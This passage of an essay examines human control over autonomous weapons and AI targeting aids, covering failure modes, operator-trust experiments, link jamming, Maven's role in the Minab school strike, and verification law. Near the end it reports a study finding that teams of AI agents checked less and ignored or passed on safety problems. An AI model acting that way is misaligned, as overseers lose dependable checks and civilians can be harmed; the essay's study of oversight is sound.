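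Crews were able to halt the Patriots after each mistake. Scharre thinks the misidentification that killed the Tornado's crew could easily have happened again, and that a version nobody could stop might have shot down far more aircraft. This is because copies of a program are likely to make the same mistake if they meet the same conditions. Soldiers also make terrible mistakes, but thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same one in the same way.

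A shared fault can make the worst case much worse without changing the average. If their errors are independent, the thousand systems that search for half an hour, each with plenty of missiles, make about 25 wrongful attacks and almost never more than 50. Suppose instead that the software makes no mistakes on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day an unusual haze causes it to classify 10 per cent of civilian vehicles as targets. The false-positive rate still averages 0.1 per cent and wrongful attacks still average 25, but on the hazy day the systems make 2,500 wrongful attacks.

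Limits on numbers would prevent most of the wrongful attacks here. If each system were a single-use munition, there would be about 930 wrongful attacks on the hazy day instead of 2,500. If the army sent 50 of the missile-carrying systems first and looked at the results before launching the rest, that first batch would make about 125. But Work expects swarms of small, cheap munitions to be useful because they present defences with many problems at once, and an army that sends them in small batches gives up much of that advantage.

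A cap on each weapon is not enough, since a limit of one attack per munition still permits a thousand attacks by a thousand munitions. Scharre wants militaries to consider the combined damage potential of all weapons of one type operating at the same time. The December 2025 Geneva draft, which referred to the scale of the whole operation, could be read as calling for the same thing.

Better AI should make serious failures rarer, but it is hard to show that it has eliminated them. Scharre cites a 2015 study in which image-recognition networks identified images that looked like static to people, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, as animals or other objects. Recognition has improved greatly since then, but an enemy who finds a similar weakness in a new system can exploit it in every copy, and has good reason to wait until most of them are in the air.

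Scharre also relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Under this theory, accidents in complex systems where one failure quickly causes another may be rare but are inevitable over a long enough period. The theory gives no accident rate, so an army can't use it to decide whether a munition should search for one hour or five. It does support some cap that works even when everybody believes the software is safe.

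Swarms are harder still to predict, because weapons that coordinate can behave as a group in ways that none of them would alone. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm whose performance can only be expressed in probabilities. As stated, this objection seems too broad, because commanders also rely on probabilities when they fire artillery. It seems to hold for a new swarm in a new place, because nobody has records for one comparable to gunners' long records of where shells land.

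### Weapons that update their picture of the scene

A Harpy needs tight limits on time and area partly because it can't detect a school bus that stops beside the radar it is attacking. A munition with good cameras and software might detect the bus and break off the attack, hours after its crew last looked at the area. Its information would be more recent than the commander's, so perhaps it should be allowed more time and a larger area.

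SIPRI describes a school of thought which holds that more sophisticated weapons need less control by their users during an attack. *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS*, a Canberra Working Group proposal published by E-International Relations, takes a more moderate position and makes the permissible duration depend on the weapon's capabilities and limitations and on military necessity. The C-RAM gives this view some support, because its firing zones change with the air traffic and the base doesn't have to keep all aircraft away.

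The ICRC's position implies that the limit has a different purpose, to protect the commander's ability to foresee the weapon's effects. The ICRC argues that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a human can assess whether the attack is lawful. The commander therefore has to assess every possible strike in advance, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change. What the weapon detects an hour later can't inform that assessment. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) similarly recommends that American policy define human judgement throughout the engagement, and not focus too narrowly on what an operator can do after activation.

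There are also relevant facts that no sensor on the weapon can detect. A munition searching for rocket launchers might track every vehicle in its search area perfectly and still have no information about a ceasefire signed after launch. It would also miss a change of plan that had made the launchers unimportant. Such a change could make the attack unlawful, because an object is a lawful target only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time.

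The ICRC is right that the commander has to foresee what will happen, but a commander can also foresee how the weapon will respond to changes. If realistic tests show that a munition reliably breaks off its attack when people come within 100 metres of the target, the commander can rely on that at launch. Some possible events, such as a bus stopping nearby, are then less of a reason to rule out a long search.

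Better perception is a good reason to allow a munition a longer search if it uses new information only to hold fire, because every attack it makes is then one that the commander had already allowed for. It is a poor reason if the munition can also move to a new search area, add a type of target or reassign attacks among a swarm, since it may then carry out attacks that nobody considered. Scharre observes that more sophisticated systems can cope with more situations but are harder for their operators to predict.

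Even a munition whose AI can only decide to hold fire needs a time limit, because better cameras don't make ceasefires or changes of plan less likely. News of these can reach the munition only by radio, so a crew with a working link could let it search for longer than a crew without one.

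## Human supervision and the power to stop an attack

Besides passing on news of a ceasefire, a crew in contact with a munition might choose every target, approve or reject targets the munition selects, or only watch and stop an attack that looks wrong. People call all three roles human supervision, but they fail in different ways, and better AI affects them differently.

### Five levels of control

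Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can abort.
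5. Software selects and attacks targets within goals that people set beforehand, and nobody intervenes after that.

The Phalanx normally works at level 4 and the Harpy at level 5. At the first three levels, the weapon does nothing until a person acts. At level 4, the attack goes ahead even if the operator is distracted. At level 5, people control the weapon only through the conditions they set before launch.

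Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 unless states agree on an exception. They would consider level 3 for targets that people have mapped in advance, or for deserts and high seas with no civilians. Level 4 might be acceptable for purely defensive weapons such as the Phalanx. They rule out level 5 unless the area and time are limited enough that every choice of target can clearly be traced to a person. A Harpy searching for hours could not meet that condition.

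They also treat loitering, swarming and learned decision-making as reasons for closer control, because each can make a weapon harder to predict. A munition improved through machine learning might therefore face stricter supervision than the cruder one it replaced. Stricter supervision makes sense for software that keeps learning during a mission, but is less convincing for software that engineers froze and tested beforehand, which may behave more predictably than the old program.

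At least one air force has chosen closer human control for its own reasons. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could only work autonomously, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify it so that a person could select the target with a laser.

### What makes control meaningful

The British organisation Article 36 has promoted the phrase "meaningful human control" since 2013. Many governments liked it, partly because it was vague enough for them to agree on. Roff and Moyes (2016) tried to define the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats in Geneva.

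They start from two premises. A machine that applies force with no human control at all is widely seen as unacceptable. And a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. From these they derive four requirements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the place where it will operate
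- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention
- accountability for the people involved

Better AI could help with the first requirement, but a more reliable munition doesn't by itself let its user know what is happening on the road below or give anyone a chance to stop the attack.

Roff and Moyes accept that some systems work faster than people can, and say that another system or process could intervene instead. An automatic cut-off might therefore satisfy the requirement of timely intervention even if nobody could veto an attack.

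Roff and Moyes are stricter about how often people must decide. They say a weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to, and each attack needs its own human legal judgement. But they acknowledge that the law does not define how large an area or how long a period one "attack" can cover. An army could call a day-long search a single attack and claim to have exercised control once, at launch. Roff and Moyes want the principle of human control to prevent this, but a numerical limit on area and duration would do so more reliably.

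### What a veto needs

To stop a wrongful attack, an operator needs a working link to the weapon, enough time, information that reveals the mistake, and the willingness to overrule the machine. If any of these is missing, the operator won't stop the attack, even with the formal authority to do so.

Time is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a warship's radar first detects a missile 25 km away, and the ship's gun has to start firing by the time the missile is 2 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers those 23 km in 77 seconds. If the radar and computer take 8 seconds to track the missile, classify it and aim the gun, the operator has 69 seconds. A faster missile, or one that the radar detects late because it flies low over rough water, leaves much less:

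| Distance at detection | Missile speed | Time until the gun must fire | Time left for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 300 m/s | 77 s | 69 s |
| 25 km | 900 m/s | 26 s | 18 s |
| 10 km | 300 m/s | 27 s | 19 s |
| 10 km | 900 m/s | 9 s | 1 s |

The distances and processing times are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any such defence. If an operator needs 10 seconds to read the display, check whether a friendly aircraft might be there, and decide, they have time to assess a single missile properly in every case but the last. If four missiles arrive together, checking them one by one takes 40 seconds, and only the first case allows that long.

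In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) reports that air-defence operators often have only a couple of seconds to decide. With the French Crotale system, the operator can override the automatic selection only for a limited time.

Better AI would not help much here. Software that took 3 seconds instead of 8 would give the operator 5 more seconds, but in the last row of the table the operator would still have only 6. Detecting the missile farther away or having fewer missiles to assess would help more.

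If the operator doesn't respond in time, a weapon that needs approval doesn't fire, while one that the operator can only veto does. On a ship, requiring approval may let a missile hit, and allowing only a veto may mean the gun fires at a friendly aircraft. A veto is probably better for a ship under attack in empty waters. For a munition over a road, approval is better because waiting usually means missing a truck.

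Operators' lack of information is a harder problem than their lack of time. Bode describes how automation turned air-defence operators from active controllers into passive supervisors. They have little to do until they suddenly have to intervene, and then they must act very quickly, with a machine they may not fully understand. If all they see is a symbol marked "hostile", they have no independent reason to doubt it.

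Amoroso and Tamburrini want operators to see the data the machine used and an explanation of its choice. For split-second defence, they suggest using colours to show how closely an incoming object resembles known projectiles. They concede that some defensive functions may be too fast for people to follow at all.

### The Patriot shootings

American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in 2003, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. But they describe a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an automated decision aid made an error and the established practice was to default to the automated settings.

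Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the shootings as a tragic example of automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that this bias can persist even when other information contradicts the machine.

Operator bias seems to explain only part of why crews wrongly trust a machine. If an army's procedures favour the automatic setting, a crew that trusts the machine may simply be doing what the army trained it to do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) likewise attributes such errors to decisions high up in the organisation instead of to operator bias. The cause affects the remedy, because teaching crews to be more sceptical won't help much if their orders tell them to rely on the machine.

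### Experiments on trust in machines

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice from AI in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

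In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser was well tested or still in testing, and whether the suggestion was right. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with a suggestion.

When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching answers was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners tend to distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts are closer to the right level. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The switching rate combines responses to good and bad advice, so a low rate could reflect either good judgement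 or stubbornness.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, separating good advice from bad. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. In only the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

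The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested their adviser was. Their greater knowledge of AI may explain the difference, but they had also been much better at the task during practice. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

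The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, which would make distrust far more common than excessive trust. These figures are doubtful. The study counts people as rejecting correct advice if they did not switch to it, and the number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figures seem to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer and people had no reason to switch.

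*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, provides more evidence of distrust. They built a replica of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information, according to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026).

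Shereshevsky found no automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. The comparison shows which source participants trusted more, but not how many of the software's mistakes they would catch. Participants may also have been more careful because they knew researchers were studying them.

An Australian experiment came closer to the work of a person supervising a gun. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets play gunners protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger approached with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

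The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. Right labels did not noticeably help, even though in one set of clips the cadets made significantly more mistakes when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

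These results count against the idea that people automatically approve whatever a machine proposes. They are weaker evidence of how a supervisor would behave hours into a quiet shift. The aircraft experiments had ten rounds, with advice that was wrong about half the time, and the Australian experiment had 12 clips. No participant had seen weeks of correct results that would give them a reason to stop checking.

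### When the enemy jams the link

An enemy can jam a weapon's radio link by transmitting noise on the frequencies it uses. A weapon that needs approval for each attack then can't attack, but if the operator has only a veto, the order to stop doesn't arrive and the attack goes ahead.

Engineers can make a veto safer by letting the weapon attack only while it receives a regular signal from its operator. But then an enemy can protect its tanks by jamming the signal, just as it could if the weapon needed approval to attack.

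A rule that requires a veto must therefore specify what happens when the link fails. If the weapon may carry on, the enemy can end supervision by jamming the link, and jamming is likely to be strongest around the targets that armies most want to attack. If the weapon must stop, much of the reason for building such munitions disappears, as it might under the Senate committee's draft. The choice hardly arises for a gun on a ship, since the operator is on board and doesn't need a radio to switch it off.

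*Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a paper by a US Army colonel, proposes that a weapon should generally not attack after it loses contact with its operators. Bell would allow exceptions for specific situations that commanders had examined before launch, within strict limits on area and time. The weapon would also need a safe way to end its mission, such as returning to base or deactivating itself.

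An army could apply this by giving a munition wider limits while an operator can stop it and narrower limits when that supervision is lost. The munition that hunts rocket launchers, for example, might search its whole 20-by-20-kilometre box for two hours while supervised. If it lost the link, it might attack only inside a two-kilometre square that the crew had checked in the past 15 minutes, and otherwise fly home.

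Without such a rule, armies will be tempted to let munitions carry on. Bode finds that many loitering munitions appear to have a latent ability to attack without human approval, even though most manufacturers say a person stays involved. She warns that armies with this ability may eventually use it. Better AI doesn't restore the operator's power to call off an attack, but it does increase the temptation, because a munition that recognises targets well can finish its attack without help.

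### If the machines make fewer mistakes

As software improves, supervisors have fewer errors to correct, and their own errors matter more. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 100 would be wrongful, and a supervisor stops half of the wrongful ones and mistakenly stops 2 per cent of the rest. The veto prevents 50 wrongful attacks but also blocks 18 lawful ones.

If better software proposes only 10 wrongful attacks in 1,000, the same supervisor stops 5 of them, along with about 20 lawful attacks. Whether the veto is now harmful depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. It may well be worth letting four army trucks escape to spare one truck full of civilians, but letting four missiles through to spare one friendly aircraft could lead to the loss of a ship and its crew.

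Human correction can cause harm, as it did in the *Vincennes* shooting. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Better software could also make supervisors less attentive. An operator who has seen 990 correct proposals may barely look at the next one, and the remaining mistakes are likely to be unusual ones. If the supervisor in the example caught only 10 per cent of the wrongful attacks instead of half, 9 would go ahead instead of 5.

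That is still far fewer than the 50 that went ahead with the old software, so inattention does not necessarily cancel out the improvement. Inattention becomes dangerous if an army relies on the supervisor to justify other changes, such as searching for longer or in a busier area.

There is some evidence for this effect. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. But because that finding compares steady accuracy with changing accuracy, it doesn't show what happens when a system that is right 99 per cent of the time improves to 99.9 per cent.

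Researchers could test whether supervisors stay alert as software improves by giving trained operators long shifts with software of different accuracy and planting identical mistakes in each version, including some unusual ones. The mistakes have to be identical because those that better software still makes tend to be harder to spot, and even an alert person might miss them. The researchers would record how many planted mistakes the operators caught, how many correct proposals they wrongly stopped, and how well the software would have done alone. This would be a better test than counting interventions, which should become rarer as software improves whether or not people stay alert.

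If operators caught the planted mistakes just as often with the more accurate software, inattention would not be the problem. If they also made results worse than the software alone, the argument for dropping the veto as a check on errors would be strong, at least in missile defence. If operators caught fewer mistakes as the software became more accurate, it might be better to keep the supervisor but change the job, with shorter shifts, regular practice on planted mistakes, or approval of each attack where time allows.

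Neither result would settle the question for people who want supervision for other reasons. Bode lists several, including accountability, slowing decisions down and protecting human dignity, and recommends that states specify which of these goals each person in the process should serve. As the software improves, an operator becomes less useful for catching errors but not for slowing an attack down, though a two-second window for a veto is too short for that.

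## Software that selects targets outside the weapon

Software in a headquarters may find a target, rank it and match it to a missile before anyone looks at it and an operator approves the attack. The limits on targets, area, duration and supervision mostly apply to weapons that both select and attack targets. If the selection happens outside the weapon, an army can obey all of those limits and still let software choose most of what it destroys.

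### Splitting the weapon in two

The imagined munition that hunts rocket launchers carries its own camera and recognition software, and searches a 20-by-20-kilometre box. An army could get much the same result from software at headquarters and a far simpler missile:

1. Drones and satellites photograph the box, and recognition software marks every object that might be a launcher.
2. The software compares these objects with intercepted radio signals and older reports, and gives each one a score.
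3. It ranks the candidates by how important they are and how soon they might move.
4. It matches each candidate to a missile with enough range and a suitable warhead.
5. An officer reads the list and approves targets.
6. Each missile flies to the coordinates it received and explodes.

The missile doesn't select its target, so it isn't an autonomous weapon. A person approved the target, so Directive 3000.09 treats the missile as semi-autonomous at most and requires no senior review. Limits on a weapon's area and duration of operation hardly matter, because the missile flies to one point in a few minutes, while the software can search a whole country for months. A cap on attacks per missile doesn't limit the total number of attacks either.

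On Amoroso and Tamburrini's five-level scale, this arrangement has more human control than the Harpy because a person approves every target. But an officer who has 15 seconds for each target on a list may decide less than a Harpy's crew, who choose which radar signals count as hostile and where the weapon looks for them.

The army could also change a setting so that the software sends coordinates to a missile whenever a candidate scores above 95 per cent, without involving the officer. Nobody would then have chosen any of the targets, even though the missile would be the same.

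### Israel's systems in Gaza

The Israeli military has publicised a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", which produces target recommendations for human analysts. Outsiders know much less about how analysts use these recommendations. A SIPRI essay says only that Israel has "reportedly" used decision-support systems to inform its targeting in Gaza.

The most serious allegations come from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that the army knew about 10 per cent of these identifications were wrong, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described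 Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

If the officers' figures are right, one person could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Only the army's logs could show how long reviewers actually spent on each person. Even if every allegation is true, the proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would not have applied, because people ordered the strikes and the bombs used were ordinary ones.

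### Maven in the war on Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and calculate the fuel and munitions for a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Staff can plan in minutes what used to take hours or days. CSIS reports that the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme in March 2026, with its own place in the budget process.

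Software of this kind can matter a great deal without making any decision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's recognition software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander decided to call in an attack on the vehicle, but might never have considered it without the software. A survivor said that he and the two friends killed beside him were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected.

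Shabibi also examined Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's AI in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The article's title refers to increased harm. But the military keeps secret how many strikes the software aided, so a rise in harm after its introduction does not show that the software caused it.

Maven was used on a much larger scale in Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

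A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. People could still have checked them all. Seven reviewers working round the clock and dividing the targets between them could spend ten minutes on each, and many targets had been on lists for years. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, and that mistakes will follow.

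### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. By June the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. Unnamed American officials have confirmed US involvement to several news organisations.

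The building had once been part of that base. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up around it, the watchtowers came down, and the school gained three public entrances and a painted sports field, according to Just Security. Reuters found in a visual investigation that the school had also had a public website for years (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, carried by The Business Standard).

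Most accounts agree that outdated intelligence was a cause. According to press reports summarised in a letter from 25 senators (Senator Schiff's office, 2026), an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool with no link to the database the military uses to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry.

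Sources disagree about how much the AI contributed to the error. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built the target lists over many years. He argued that AI would probably not have made the error, because software could have compared old satellite images with new ones or found the school through an internet search.

By September, Bloomberg was reporting that an unreleased Pentagon review listed reliance on Palantir's AI as one of several causes of the strike, alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who work on preventing civilian harm. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only the AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus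 gave his opinion that a person made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

These accounts can be reconciled, since people could have left a false label in a database and Maven could then have turned it into a recommendation that officers trusted. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which simply copies existing military tasks can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions.

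Better detection might not have helped. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence and staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, the software had already flagged the problem. It is unclear whether anyone vetted the target, an optional step in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind it.

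A UN fact-finding mission rejected the idea that the missiles were meant for the neighbouring base and hit the school by accident. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. This is consistent with the account of outdated intelligence, since a crew can deliberately aim at a building it wrongly believes is military.

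Investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April. An official told reporters that the report had been delayed since then by the need to examine failures that went back years, according to KEYT. The senators demanded the full report by 20 July. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, though it had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November.

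The military has also weakened its ability to learn from the strike. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and officials told The Intercept (2026) that it may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Without findings from an investigation, nobody outside the military can tell whether Maven added an error, passed one on or gave a warning that people ignored, and each would call for a different remedy.

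### What should count as the weapon

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, writing for CSIS, want Directive 3000.09 to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, whether it is built into a munition or runs as software that commands one. They argue that the directive already defines autonomy by what a system does, so limiting its coverage to the drone or missile leaves out the software that selects the target.

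Their definition would cover the imagined headquarters system if the army removed the officer, and the software would then need senior review. While the officer remains, whether the definition covers the system depends on how "capable" is interpreted. If the army could remove the officer just by changing a setting, the software is arguably capable of selecting and engaging targets alone, even while the officer approves each one.

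Bondar and Mande add that the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. This is much broader than their definition and would include the software that sorts satellite images and perhaps the software that delivers fuel. Senior officials could not review all of that carefully, so the narrower definition is the better proposal.

Bondar and Mande say that people still read the directive as if only the thing that applies force were a weapon. The directive's definition doesn't say that, but the reading has practical advantages. A missile is easy to identify, while almost any database or map can influence a strike, and commanders who use bad software are still bound by the law of war. But in the imagined system without an officer, the missile wouldn't count as autonomous, because it selects nothing, and the software wouldn't count as a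 weapon, because it applies no force. The system would therefore escape the directive's rules on autonomous weapons even though it kills without any human choosing the target.

Just Security proposes, more modestly, that the Pentagon clarify how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be, and where software that plans and carries out several steps fits in. The first clarification would help if the officer approved targets in batches. Approving "the launchers of the battalion we saw this morning" might count as selecting a specific group, while approving "everything above 95 per cent" should not. But clearer terms would not settle whether the headquarters software is part of the weapon. Just Security acknowledges that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any single weapon.

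The Geneva report may already go further than the American directive. In its essay, SIPRI judged that the draft definition would not cover decision-support systems. But the adopted definition depends on what a combination of components can do, so it seems to cover the imagined system without an officer. Sari criticises the phrase "operating together" as loose, but that looseness allows the definition to cover software in a headquarters.

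Another option is to write separate rules for decision support. SIPRI explains why states might hesitate to add decision support to the existing talks, though it doesn't propose separate rules. States took years to agree on a rough description of autonomous weapons, and adding other technologies could send them "back to square one". But separate talks could duplicate work or produce incompatible rules, and the large military powers might stay out of them. China abstained on a 2024 General Assembly resolution on military AI.

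Separate rules would suit the imagined system best while it still includes the officer. They could set a maximum age for intelligence, require vetting, and forbid approving a target until a named person has resolved every alert. They could also require staff to record how long each review took and to check what each strike hit. Lewis considers that check more important than whether a human or a machine made the decision.

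The Minab strike is stronger evidence for this approach than for a wider definition. If a person made the final decision, Bondar and Mande's definition would probably not have covered the strike, unless Maven could also have ordered it alone. If CNN's sources are right, a rule against approving any target with an unresolved alert might have prevented it. But rules about how officers review targets have no effect once an army no longer has officers review them. That case requires a wider definition, so the two proposals work better together than as alternatives.

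### Language models and teams of agents

General-purpose language models are already used in this work. According to The New York Times (2026), Anthropic's Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, though that may be the output of the whole system rather than of Claude alone. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the American government said in court that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, helped enable strikes on Iran.

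Older recognition software looks for shapes it has learned. According to Air Force Times, in Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old, and better image recognition alone would not correct a false database entry.

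A language model can read an analyst's remark from 2019, compare it with the database and search for the school's website. This is useful, and some targeting experts want automated checks like these. But a model that condenses 40 documents into a paragraph can also leave out the one sentence that mattered, and the officer could not tell from the summary. A ban on fully autonomous weapons, including the one Anthropic insisted on in its dispute with the Pentagon, does not cover supplying such summaries.

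Models can now also work as agents, carrying out a series of steps towards a goal. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that plan, test and execute actions alongside commanders. In the imagined headquarters, one agent might search the images, another rank the candidates, a third check them against a list of protected sites and a fourth assign the missiles. No single agent would both select and engage a target, so Bondar and Mande's phrase "any agent" would need to cover a group of agents acting together.

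A checking agent may not make up for a hurried officer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that teams of AI agents could act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks, largely because responsibility was spread across the team. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Letting the agents criticise one another did not reliably help, but naming one of them as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

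The experiments did not involve military targeting and did not measure how often a team would propose a school. They suggest that an army should test the whole team together, because agents that check carefully on their own may not do so in a group. An army that counts a checking agent as a safeguard should find out whether that agent uses different information from the others. If all four agents rely on the same outdated database, the checker will find that the school is listed as a naval base and approve it as a target.

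## Legal judgement and responsibility

An officer who approves a building on a target list at least knows which building it is, but the crew of an autonomous weapon makes its last decision before anybody knows what the weapon will attack. That makes it harder to say who has to check the target and who should answer for the deaths if the check fails.

### The duty to verify a target

Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the people who plan an attack or decide to launch it must take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective and that no rule of the Protocol protects it. The same duty exists in customary law, so it also binds states outside the treaty.

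Sari argues that the duty concerns the individual object, not its class. Rocket launchers are military objectives, but an attacker still has to establish whether the vehicle in front of a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reasoned the same way in a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. It did not accept the bare claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls, but looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. Attackers also have to keep checking until the attack starts, since a headquarters may stop being a military objective once the troops have left it.

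States disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Norway's military manual requires that a target be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Whether a weapon's checks are good enough also depends on where the army uses it. In the earlier example of 20 tanks among 2,000 vehicles, half of the munitions' alerts were wrong, so an attack based on an alert would fail the Norwegian test. In the emptier area, 99 per cent of the alerts were right, so the same software would probably pass.

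Sari thinks no fixed threshold is right, because the certainty required depends on what the attack would gain and how bad a mistake would be. If so, a manufacturer can't set the threshold in advance, and a commander has to choose it for each mission.

### How people and machines divide the work

Armies rarely select a target in one step. In NATO's process for planned attacks, political leaders decide what kinds of target the military may consider. Analysts find candidates and build a file on each, other staff check the quality of the intelligence, and reviewers decide whether the target is lawful. The commander then approves a list in order of priority. Just before firing, the crew confirms that the object in view is the one on the list. Candidates drop out along the way, so Sari describes selection as a process of narrowing. An autonomous weapon takes over only the last part of this process.

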